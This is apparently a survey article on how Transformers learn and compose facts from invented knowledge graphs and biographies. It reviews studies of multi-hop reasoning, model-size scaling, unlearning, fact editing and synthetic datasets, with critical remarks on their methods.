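Later studies tested the two positions in the chain separately. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of graph but also asked questions in which only one of the two facts had never been part of a combination in training. The model first memorised its training text, then generalised to new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations. Much later, it also learned to answer questions in which the first fact was the one never combined in training, but it never learned to answer those in which the second was.

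To test whether the position was responsible, the researchers removed certain facts from the second position in every training question but kept them in the first. The model then failed on exactly the test questions that needed one of those facts in the second position. It became able to use facts sooner when they appeared more often in that position. Surprisingly, a model trained only on two-hop questions, without the atomic facts, still learned to answer new two-hop questions, though more slowly.

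In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined what the upper layers learn from a single fact. When the model reads "Ben married to", the lower layers identify Dina, and the upper layers only turn that internal representation into her name. A simple linear formula reproduced this step almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers instead receive a representation of Ben and have to look up his wife. The researchers therefore trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although the model still hadn't seen any combination that included those facts.

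Another remedy is to supply the missing practice. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired each unpractised fact with random practised ones, in both the first and second positions. Their model, whose layers share weights, then needed 300,000 steps to reach a result that otherwise took more than a million. When they added practice in the second position only, accuracy also rose late and looked like grokking, but the middle entity no longer appeared in the model's intermediate layers. High accuracy on unseen combinations therefore does not prove that a model follows each link to the answer.

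Facts from real sources give models less practice at deduction. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) estimate that a set of questions based on Wikipedia has only about one deduced fact for every two atomic ones. They raised the ratio by having a language model generate more facts, and a small GPT-2 then answered nearly all the comparison questions correctly. The added facts often helped even when they were false. Abramov and colleagues treat a ratio of about 3.6 as a threshold for generalization, whereas Wang, Yue and colleagues report that the ratio affects how quickly models generalize. Comparison is also the task on which plain Transformers can handle facts they have not practised using in deductions.

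### Reusing the same layers

If models fail because facts in the lower layers are out of reach by the time they are needed, going through the same layers again could help. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained a block of four layers that processes each question several times, feeding its output back in as input. They used the random graph with the same 5% of unpractised facts. With one pass, the model is an ordinary four-layer Transformer, and it failed completely on combinations of those facts. With two passes it began to succeed, and with four it succeeded after about 2,000 training epochs instead of 7,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes through the block, remained at zero accuracy.

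The model learned in three stages. It fitted its training text after about 100 passes over the data and mastered the unpractised facts after about 10,000. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes earlier looped models as slow to train and imperfect on such facts, and reports near-perfect accuracy in far fewer steps with a modified design.

Looping doesn't make new facts fully usable either. He, Zhang and colleagues taught their trained models 2,000 new atomic facts. The models could use a new fact as the first link almost at once, but failed when it was the second link, even when they had correctly found the middle entity. To use it there, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples.

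An ordinary Transformer can also answer two-hop questions without having seen any in training, if the graph is simple enough. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added lines to the training text in which each middle entity is followed by itself, as in "Ben → Ben". The text contained both links of every chain but no two-hop questions. With one relation for each link, accuracy on two-hop questions was close to 100%, but it fell steadily as the number of relations for the first link rose from one to nine.

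This happens because the model learns a shortcut. In the simplest case, Ben's token learns to support two answers, "Ben" from the added line and "Dina" from his marriage. Ada's token only has to learn to support "Ben", but training favours weights in which tokens share structure, so Ada's token also picks up some of Ben's support for "Dina". When the question asks for a spouse, the relation rules out "Ben" and leaves "Dina" as the top answer. Lin and colleagues showed that even a one-layer model that only adds up its tokens' contributions can do this. If Ada is connected to nine people by nine relations, her token picks up support for nine different spouses, and the shortcut becomes unreliable.

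### More links need more examples

With enough examples, an ordinary Transformer can follow chains longer than two links. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many examples it needs. They arranged 500 people in five tiers of 100. Each person had 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", leading to random people in the next tier. They trained a GPT-2 model on a profile of every person and a random selection of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested it on questions it hadn't seen.

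They began with 20,000 two-hop questions and multiplied that number for longer chains until accuracy passed 80%:

| Links | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Needed after easier questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (smallest number tried) | 50% | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100,000 |

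Accuracy was only 6.3% with half as many four-link questions. Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of links. In a smaller graph with ten relations, three links required 5 times as many questions as two, and four links required 20 times as many as two.

The trend is based on three chain lengths, and the model might have needed fewer than 20,000 questions for two links. The model needed more examples with each added link, but these were a smaller share of the possible questions, so it was generalising more widely from the examples it saw.

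Longer chains involve more facts and more ways of combining relations. To find out which made the task harder, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question. The model still had to join four facts, but 20,000 questions were then enough. The difficulty therefore came mainly from the number of relation sequences, which grows by a factor of 20 with each link.

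The last column of the table gives the number of questions needed when the model first practised on shorter chains. This practice cut the number needed for four-hop questions by a factor of 20, whereas mixing short and long chains from the start helped only a little. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model builds the first lookup in its lower layers and then adds later ones above it. Their interventions inside a four-hop model fit this explanation, because changing the first middle person had an effect mostly in the first layer, and changing later people had an effect in successively higher layers.

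They also prove a lower bound on depth for the hardest graphs, assuming that attention doesn't depend on which person the question names:

L ≥ k / (8 p d H)

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of links, p the number of bits of precision, d the width of the model and H the number of attention heads. For a small GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million links. The proof shows that depth must eventually grow as chains get longer, but the evidence that four links take several layers comes from the experiments.

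Sharing layers can avoid exponential growth. Kohli and colleagues gave a looped model at most 15,000 examples of each chain length, introducing longer chains only after it had mastered shorter ones. It needed over 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four links, but few more to learn chains of up to 19. The best models trained on chains of at most 12 links could handle 19 when allowed more passes through the block, though too many passes made their answers worse.

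### How large a model needs to be

The questions in these studies state every relation in the chain. In the rule-grown graphs of Wang, Tan and colleagues, a single relation such as "grandmother of" stands for the whole chain. They used these graphs to find the smallest model that can infer withheld facts as well as any other model.

For each model size, they took the lowest test loss the model reached at any point in training. The optimal size is the smallest whose lowest loss is within a small margin ε of the best that any size achieves:

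N*(G) = min { N : lowest loss with N parameters ≤ lowest loss with any number + ε }

The phrase "any point in training" matters because, when all models train for a long time, the final test loss forms a U-shaped curve as model size increases. Models that are too small can't capture the graph, and those that are too large overfit, so they keep improving on the training triples while getting worse on withheld ones. A large model can still match the best loss if the researcher stops its training in time. Wang, Yue and colleagues did not find that larger models did worse, perhaps because their graph had a single rule without exceptions.

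To predict the optimal size, Wang, Tan and colleagues define graph search entropy, a measure of how much information it takes to describe a random walk through the graph:

H(G) = N_e × (log₂ λ + H_r)

N_e is the number of entities. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix A, a table that records which entities link to which. In a large graph, the number of routes with n steps grows roughly as λⁿ, so log₂ λ is the information in each choice of the next entity. H_r is the average uncertainty about which relation the walk follows:

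H_r = −Σ_i ρ_i Σ_r S_i(r) log₂ S_i(r)

Here ρ_i is the share of time the walk spends at entity i, and S_i(r) is the probability that it leaves i along relation r. Both come from ψ, the eigenvector for λ. The share ρ_i is ψ_i² / Σ_k ψ_k², and the walk goes from i to j with probability (A_ij / λ) × (ψ_j / ψ_i).

For example, in the random graph with 2,000 entities, every entity has 20 links with 20 different relations, so λ is 20 and all the links are equally likely. Choosing the next entity takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits, and choosing the relation takes another 4.32 bits. The graph search entropy is therefore 2,000 × 8.64, or about 17,300 bits.

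Across the generated graphs, the optimal model size rose nearly linearly with this entropy (R² = 0.85). Each additional bit required about 124 more parameters, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The real graph FB15K-237 fell close to the same line. The optimal size increased with the number of entities, relations or triples. The number of rules affected accuracy but hardly changed the optimal size.

Wang, Tan and colleagues contrast their 0.008 bits per parameter with the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for storing facts. The ratio of 250 is misleading because the first figure counts graph search entropy and the second counts stored facts, a difference that Wang, Tan and colleagues acknowledge. The random graph contains about 620,000 bits of atomic facts, 36 times its graph search entropy. Storing those facts at 2 bits per parameter would take 310,000 parameters. The scaling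 law, if it extends to this graph, gives 2.1 million, only about seven times as many.

Short training may partly explain even that gap. In 10,000 steps of 1,024 triples each, the models saw each of 100,000 triples about 100 times, and after 100 exposures Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. The small effect of the number of rules also suggests that most of the parameters are used to store the graph.

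Wang, Tan and colleagues also prove that optimal model size grows in proportion to graph search entropy. But they assume that the number of coefficients needed to describe an entity's links grows at most in proportion to the entropy of those links. This assumption already builds in much of the linear relationship, so their experiments are better evidence for it than the proof.

### A hundred thousand people with friends and enemies

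The studies of unpractised facts mostly used symbols. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues studied the same question using English biographies. They generated 100,000 people with the six attributes used by Allen-Zhu and Li and gave each person one friend and one enemy.

Karmim and colleagues divided the people into two populations of 50,000. Each person's friends and enemies came from that person's own population, so no chain crossed between the two. Every person had five reworded and reordered biographies. For the first population only, the researchers also added text that combined facts, which made up 70% of the training tokens in most runs. They then fine-tuned the model on one-, two- and three-hop questions about three quarters of the first population. They tested it on the remaining quarter (the "exposed" people) and on the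 second population (the "unexposed" people).

Without any added text, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters answered 97% of one-hop questions in both groups but only about 1% of two-hop questions. The nine kinds of added text differed in format and in whether they named the middle person. For example, "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" includes her name, while "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" omits it. The triples stated the same facts using special markers.

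| Text added about the first population | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, unexposed | One-hop, unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Sentences without the middle person | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Sentences with the middle person | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Triples without the middle person | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Triples with the middle person | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
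| Both kinds of triple | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Both kinds of sentence | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Both kinds of sentence and triple | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| All of the above | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The scores of 0.01 to 0.02 for unexposed people are about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer, mainly by naming New York as the city of work. Some of the added text also made the model worse at single facts about these people, probably because it left less room for their biographies. But the model scored zero even on two-hop questions for which it got both single facts right, so this doesn't explain the failure on two-hop questions. A Llama-style model of the same size did almost the same, scoring 0.78 at best for exposed people and 0.01 to 0.02 for unexposed people in nearly every run. Larger GPT-2 models, with up to 774 million parameters and no added text, also scored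 0.01.

The 0.76 is harder to interpret. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they describe no step that kept the answers out of the added text, which drew on the whole first population, including the people in the test. If that text stated that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, a model could recall this as a single fact about Marcus without using the link through Delia. The text had ample room for such statements, because the triples without the middle person added about 68 million distinct tokens, or 85 for each of the 800,000 two-hop facts about the first population.

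Several results fit recall better than inference. Text that named the middle person did not help on its own, although it showed exactly how the two facts connect. Accuracy on three-hop questions never exceeded 2%. A model that joins facts should do better when it knows both of them, but with the best mixture of texts, the model correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions for which it knew both single facts, compared with 76% of all two-hop questions. The two percentages may come from different runs, but the same gap appears for every kind of text that worked. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations for particular people instead of a reusable skill.

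### What "necessary" can mean

Some language models can make this kind of inference without exposure to combined facts during their original training, contrary to Karmim and colleagues' claim that such exposure is necessary. Looped models have joined pairs of facts that never appeared in any combination. Lin and colleagues got two-hop answers from an ordinary GPT-2 whose training text contained no combinations, although it used a shortcut that works well only in simple graphs.

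The evidence for this requirement is much stronger for ordinary Transformers with standard training. Wang, Yue and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Karmim and colleagues all failed to get one to use an unpractised fact as the second link. The failures occurred with both symbols and English, and in one case persisted after 2 million steps. A mechanism also explains why. But the requirement seems to apply only to the second link, because Ye and colleagues' model eventually used unpractised facts as the first. Karmim and colleagues couldn't have detected this difference because their two populations never mix, so they had no question about an unexposed person with an exposed friend.

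Karmim and colleagues tested nine text formats, a small sample of the possible ones, each at a single mixing ratio. They covered two kinds of relation and tested the added text only on models of about 124 million parameters. They argue that making a model larger can't make up for a missing training signal. That is plausible for facts stored in the wrong layers, but they didn't train larger models on the added text to test it.

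Adding some friendships between the populations to the biographies would show which position in the chain needs practice. Withholding a tenth of the two-hop facts about exposed people from the original training text, as well as from fine-tuning, would show how much of the 0.76 comes from inference.

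## Adding, changing and deleting facts with invented graphs

Teaching invented facts to a model that has already trained on web text takes less compute than training a model from scratch. Each of Abreu and colleagues' runs took at most eight hours on four Nvidia H100 chips.

### What the researcher still controls

The researcher still chooses the invented facts, their wording and the number of exposures, but cannot control what the model has already learned. For example, the model has learned that Richard is usually a man's name and that cities with similar names are often in the same country, and it can use such patterns to guess an invented fact. An invented name may also turn out to be real.

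Both problems can arise when a program generates names from letter patterns. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a generator that breaks real names into groups of two or three letters and counts which group follows which. It then draws new names with the probabilities

P(j | i) = count(i → j) / Σ_x count(i → x)

where count(i → j) is the number of times group j follows group i. This yields sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago". Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use names of the same kind, including a city called Norminsk. If an invented graph placed Norminsk in Russia, a model could guess this from the name alone. Their names went through a check meant to make matches with existing entities less likely. Even so, Alumil, one of the invented drugs, is also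 the name of a Greek aluminium company.

Researchers can argue that a model has never seen their invented facts, but they can't prove it. If the earlier training text is public, they can search it. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports counts of names in The Pile, the only text on which the Pythia models trained. There were too many names to check every one, so the researchers sampled 1,000 for each relation, half of them real and half invented. Depending on the relation, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented name 0 to 2 times. Where the median was 2, at least half of the invented names were in the text.

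If the text isn't public, a researcher can test the model before teaching it anything. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, found that their models could complete almost none of the invented documents before training on them. They acknowledge that this test assumes, without proof, that a model can complete a document only if it has trained on it. Failing the test also doesn't rule out earlier exposure, since models often can't recall facts they have seen.

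The way the researcher made the facts can provide a stronger argument that the model has not already seen them. If a program links entities at random after the model's original training has ended, the original training text can contain those links only by coincidence. The model may recognise a name, but this does not make it more likely to know the answer. The argument holds only while the data is new, because later models may train on any dataset that is online. Kirchenbauer and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both designed pipelines that can generate new versions of their data.

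### Learning from experts who make mistakes

Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented facts to find out how a model can answer more accurately than any of the people who wrote its training text. They simulated experts, each with a separate copy of an invented graph that contained some wrong facts. A program created these errors by replacing a fact's subject or object with another entity of the same type. Each training paragraph listed the facts about one entity from one expert's copy, in simple template sentences. The researchers trained the model on paragraphs from all the experts and scored its answers against the correct graph.

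In the first experiment, all the experts had the same share of correct facts, and their errors were independent. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. About 20 experts agree on the right answer while the others' errors scatter over many entities, so the right answer is usually the most common one. At temperature 1, where the model reproduces the experts' mixture of answers, its accuracy was close to that of a single expert.

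Real people often share misconceptions, in which case the most common answer can be wrong. For the second experiment, Abreu and colleagues therefore divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each expert better informed about some clusters than others. An expert wrote down a fact with probability

p = α × s + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy on that cluster and α measures how closely experts keep to what they know. Take an expert who knows 1% of the graph perfectly and is wrong about the rest. At α = 1, everything this expert writes is true. At α = 0.9, the expert also writes down a tenth of the wrong facts, and only 9% of the resulting sentences are true. With enough experts, the model's accuracy came close to 100% even when each expert knew only 1% of the graph, and it rose with α.

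Abreu and colleagues also prove a condition for the case of two experts, a and b. A model that imitates their combined text can do better than both only if

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a and r_b are the experts' scores on a question, g_a and g_b are their shares of the text about it, and E is the average over all questions. The expert who knows more about a question must therefore tend to write more about it. The experiment may not have tested shared misconceptions, though. Abreu and colleagues describe no step that gives several experts the same wrong fact, so the experts' errors could have been independent and cancelled out here too.

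The third experiment tested a model on facts that no expert could supply. Each expert knew a single cluster and made no errors, and each test question joined two facts from different clusters. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on all the single facts and on 80,000 two-hop facts, each joining two facts from the same cluster. It answered 34% of about 65,000 test questions correctly. Always guessing the entity of the right type that appears most often with the second relation would have scored 20%. Varying the wording of the paragraphs raised accuracy to 37%, and letting the model first write the entity connecting the two facts raised it above 60%.

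The score may be low because the model could save little storage by joining facts. It had to store about 54,500 single facts in any case, and memorising the two-hop facts adds 80,000 entries. Joining facts instead can require a second copy of the single facts in the upper layers, which adds as many as 54,500 entries. The total then falls from 134,500 entries to 109,000, a saving of about a fifth. In the random graph of Wang, Yue and colleagues, the saving was about three quarters.

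### Deleting a fact that others imply

Privacy law can require a developer to remove personal data from a model, but removing a single fact may not be enough. Suppose the fact is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model can still state that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone can work out the deleted fact. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, created the EDU-RELAT dataset to test for this. They had considered real knowledge graphs but found them too incomplete. For example, the graphs sometimes listed country A as a neighbour of B but not B as a neighbour of A.

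EDU-RELAT has 100 invented people from four generations, 400 family relations between them, and 300 facts about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. Its 48 rules specify which family relations imply others. One rule is that if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. This is wrong when Y is X's stepchild.

A method has fully deleted a fact only if the rules can't derive it from the facts that the model still knows. To measure this, Wu and colleagues use minimal deletion sets. Removing every fact in such a set makes the target impossible to derive, but leaving any one of them in place makes it derivable again. They calculate

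recall = (facts in the minimal set that the model has lost) / (size of the minimal set)

accuracy = (facts outside the minimal set that the model has kept) / (number of facts outside it)

Many targets have several minimal sets, and the scores use the one with the highest recall. For example, if "mother of" and "child of" imply each other in the eight triples about Ada's family, (Ada, grandmother of, Eli) can be removed along with (Ben, father of, Eli), or along with both (Ada, mother of, Ben) and (Ben, child of, Ada). A method that removes only the grandmother fact and (Ada, mother of, Ben) has a recall of 2/3 and an accuracy of 100%. But the deleted fact still follows from what remains, because (Ben, child of, Ada) is still there, and only a recall of 100% rules this out.

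Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four finished models on questions about all 700 facts until the models had memorised them. They then tried to delete 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods:

- **Gradient ascent** trains the model to increase its loss on the fact.
- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** lowers the fact's probability while limiting how far the model drifts from the original.
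- **Task vector** trains a copy of the model further on the fact and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.
- **Who's Harry Potter** trains the same kind of copy and makes the original less likely to produce the tokens that the copy favours.

The table shows how many of the other facts the models kept, on average, when recall was at least 80%:

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
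|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even in the best case, deleting one fact made the model lose about 160 others. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other damage, so the hard part was removing the facts that imply it. Most of the lost facts were other family facts. When Wu and colleagues used gradient ascent on the two Llama models, the models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

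The 80% threshold is also lenient, since a target can still be derivable at that level. However, the true recall may be somewhat higher than Wu and colleagues report, because they sampled several minimal sets for each target instead of searching for the best one, which can take too much computing.

The larger models did better, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of how facts are connected. But the four models also differ in design and in their earlier training text, which the researchers couldn't control. What a model learned earlier may also affect its score. A typical question is "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?", and the answer is "Father". A model that has learned that Richard is usually a man's name can narrow the eleven possible relations to six, so it may sometimes guess the right answer even when it has lost the fact.

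### Changing one fact in a ring

Researchers also edit models to replace a fact instead of deleting it, but in a finished model it is often unclear what else should change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, give the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller the NBA's most valuable player of 1998 instead of Michael Jordan. It is unclear whether the model should also place Miller on Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls. To avoid such questions, they trained a model from scratch on a graph whose facts depend on one another in a known way.

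The graph arranges all 2,048 numbered entities in each of three rings, in a different random order each time. In each ring, eight relations link an entity to those one to four places away in either direction. This gives 2,048 × 24 = 49,152 facts. The three orders determine all of them, so the graph contains only about 59,000 bits of information, or 1.2 per fact. Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer on random walks through the graph, written as alternating entities and relations. Depending on the ring, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen and correctly answered 79% to 94% of unseen combinations of two relations. Its internal representations of the entities also formed a ring.

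Nishi and colleagues then edited single facts with ROME, a method that changes weights in a feed-forward layer. Correcting a fact that the model had got wrong should have made it more accurate, but recall fell by about 22 percentage points on average. When they inserted false facts, the damage depended on how many places the new answer was from the old one. These are the results for a ring that the method was supposed to leave unchanged:

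| Distance between old and new answer | Change in recall (points) | Change on combined relations (points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | −5.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | −71.2 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | −78.7 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | −78.9 | 27.3 |

The last column measures how much the edit moved the entities relative to one another inside the model:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

D is a table of the distances between every pair of entity representations, and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Nishi and colleagues call the effect representation shattering. In their account, the edit distorts the ring to fit the new fact, and the model loses other facts that depend on the ring. Across the corrective edits, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

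The researchers' plots show the ring dissolving as accuracy falls. R alone can't show this, because it also rises if every distance grows by the same factor and the shape stays the same. The researchers consider the effect of an edit's distance strong evidence, though not proof, that the distortion causes the losses. A more distant edit may need a larger change to the weights, which could damage the ring and the model's recall separately. Testing random weight changes of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

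Nishi and colleagues looked for the same damage in models trained on natural text by editing facts about the months of the year, whose order forms a ring. They edited Llama 3 and Mamba, a linear model, using a successor to ROME that can change many facts at once, and made 36 edits in each run. For example, they changed the month that comes eight months after January from September to August, July or June. As the false answers moved further from the true ones, Llama's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell and its internal ring of months became more distorted. The results for Mamba were similar. However, these edits changed real facts, and the researchers had no list of everything else in the models that depended on the order of the months.

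### Invented names at test time

Invented facts can be useful even if a model never trains on them. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu and colleagues produced more than 6,000 documents in two versions with the same sentences and different names, and gave them to finished models at test time. They compare a model's scores on the two versions:

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

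Without the documents, six models scored about 20 out of 100 on 1,200 multi-hop questions with real names and close to 0 with invented ones. The models could therefore infer little from the invented names, although they might have done better on single facts, since each question required two to four of them. When Gu and colleagues supplied the relevant documents along with some irrelevant ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones.

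The gap was larger when the models had to find the documents themselves. With one search before answering, it was wider than with no documents, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between searching and reasoning, it was narrower than with no documents, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues think the gap was larger mainly because the search system, which also relies on a language model, found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented.

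In another task, the models had to get from one page to another by following links. When the pages had real names and the models could see only the links, 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 60% of Gemini's included something that hadn't appeared on the pages they had visited. One model reasoned that because Ghent is in Belgium, its page probably links to pages about Brussels. With invented names, it had no such knowledge to use. The comparison shows how much a finished model relies on what it already knows, but not how it learned those facts.

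### Invented events without a graph

*FictionalQA*, presented at ICLR in 2026, trains models on facts from stories instead of a graph. GPT-4o wrote 100 short premises, expanded each into an outline of people, places and events, and turned each outline into 15 documents, such as news articles, blog posts and corporate manuals. It also wrote 7,500 questions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept 3,036 of them after removing duplicates and those GPT-4o could answer without the documents. They mixed the documents into web text at a rate of 5%, because higher rates led the models to memorise passages word for word without any visible generalisation.

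In one test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about two thirds of the events and gave it multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about all of them:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| events in the training text | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| events left out | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. The gains differ by 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so this test doesn't clearly show that the model learned facts about particular events. It may have learned some, because training on documents about every event raised scores further. But Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned general patterns in the invented text.

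Some of the improvement came from flaws in the questions. A language model had picked the wrong options from the answers to other questions, and "Western and Eastern" was an option in about a third of the questions. Among the questions that the model being tested newly got right, it had initially chosen that phrase in 26% of those about events in the training text and 30% of those about events left out. Other questions had two nearly identical options, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity".

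Getting GPT-4o to write varied stories was also hard. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave it random words and a year for each premise and told it to avoid topics such as time travel. It still wrote many duplicate questions, and they suspect that documents about different events overlap more than they intended. With a graph, they could have looked up which facts two events share and calculated how often a model would guess the rest. They instead compared the words and names in the two groups of documents and answers, but this didn't explain why the trained model improved on only some of the left-out events.

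The outlines are the closest thing in the dataset to a list of triples. Training on them raised question scores the least, even though the models memorised them almost completely. This resembles the failure of models trained on a single fixed biography per person. But the training set had only about 66 outlines, so the models saw each one far more often than any document. The difference in wording may therefore not be the only reason for the poor result.

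## Whether the results hold for natural text

A controlled experiment can identify the cause of a result in its own corpus without showing that the same cause matters in models trained on natural text. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, held exposures constant, so the variety of their biographies must have caused the rise in accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%. But few facts on the web appear hundreds of times in one fixed wording and order, so the experiment can't show how often a lack of variety stops an ordinary model from using what it has memorised.

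Evidence from natural text is usually harder to interpret. In Part 4.2 of the same series (2026), Allen-Zhu points to three 8-billion-parameter models that Nvidia trained on 1 trillion tokens each. The one trained on Nemotron-CC, a web corpus that a language model had partly rewritten, averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks. The other two, trained on corpora that had been filtered but not rewritten, averaged 57.0 and 53.2. Allen-Zhu attributes the difference to varied wording at scale. That may be right, but the three corpora were also filtered differently, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the rewriting.

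### How generated corpora differ from natural ones

Most of the differences could bias a result in either direction:

| Difference | Why a generated corpus could be too easy | Why it could be too hard |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Facts appear hundreds of times, while many natural facts appear once or twice. | New text only adds facts to memorise and never restates old ones. |
| Uneven frequency | An average over equally common facts hides failures on rare ones. | Without a few very common people, a model takes longer to start learning about individuals. |
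| Ambiguity | Each entity usually has one name and shares it with nobody. | The text gives few clues, such as a page's topic, that could help a model place an entity. |
| Related facts side by side | A biography lists all of a person's attributes together. | The two links of a chain usually appear in separate texts. |
| Several rules at once | One rule explains the whole corpus, so a model can't confuse it with another. | Nothing in the text shows where the rule stops applying. |
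| Corpus and model size | The facts don't compete with other text for the model's capacity. | Small models may lack abilities that larger ones acquire. |

The bias therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn. For example, Hron and colleagues found that more data worsens recall. This result probably overstates how much adding web pages would worsen recall, because web pages often repeat known facts.

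There is some evidence from natural text on frequency and ambiguity. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata triples. Their models correctly answered 7.4% of all questions, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text. An average over natural facts mostly describes the rare ones, unlike an average over the invented biographies, which describes every fact in them fairly well.

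The models also learned facts better when the text named the entities instead of calling them "the team" or "he". In the biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used, every sentence contains the person's full name, so their models probably learned faster than they would have from ordinary prose with the same number of exposures.

### Biographies mixed with web text

When a model is trained only on biographies, the amount of knowledge it can store grows smoothly with its size. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* studies models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters trained on a mix of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web corpus, and biographies of invented people. The mixing ratio r is the share of tokens that come from the biographies.

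In one set of runs, models with up to 410 million parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens. The biographies covered 320,000 people, and r was between 0.1 and 0.4. Small models learned almost nothing about the people. Above a certain size, accuracy quickly rose past 60%, and this size was smaller when r was larger.

The ratio had a similar effect when the researchers kept the size fixed. A 70-million-parameter model scored 0.4%, no better than guessing, at ratios up to 0.2. It scored 0.8% at 0.25, 7% at 0.3 and 58% at 0.45 (averages of three runs). A 410-million-parameter model, trained on 1.28 million people, stayed near zero up to 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4.

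A higher ratio also means more exposures, but another comparison rules this out as the explanation. The researchers trained the smaller model for longer at lower ratios, so that it always saw each biography about 400 times:

| Mixing ratio | Total tokens | Exposures per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 billion | about 400 | 87% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | about 400 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |

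The model had enough capacity for the facts, since it learned most of them at a ratio of 0.8. At 0.2, its accuracy was still near zero after about 3,000 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li had found a milder effect when they mixed useful biographies with many useless ones, but in their case 1,000 exposures restored most of the lost capacity.

The researchers explain the thresholds by comparing the value of storing different things. Training rewards a model for lowering its average loss over all the text. One bit of capacity spent on the biographies lowers that loss by r × p, where p is the frequency of each fact within the biographies. A bit spent on web text is worth less in a larger model, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A × M^(−α), plus a constant, a fact is worth storing only if

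r × p > (1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α−1)

Below that point, a model uses its capacity best by learning none of the biographies. So when r is small, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should be proportional to 1 / M^(α+1).

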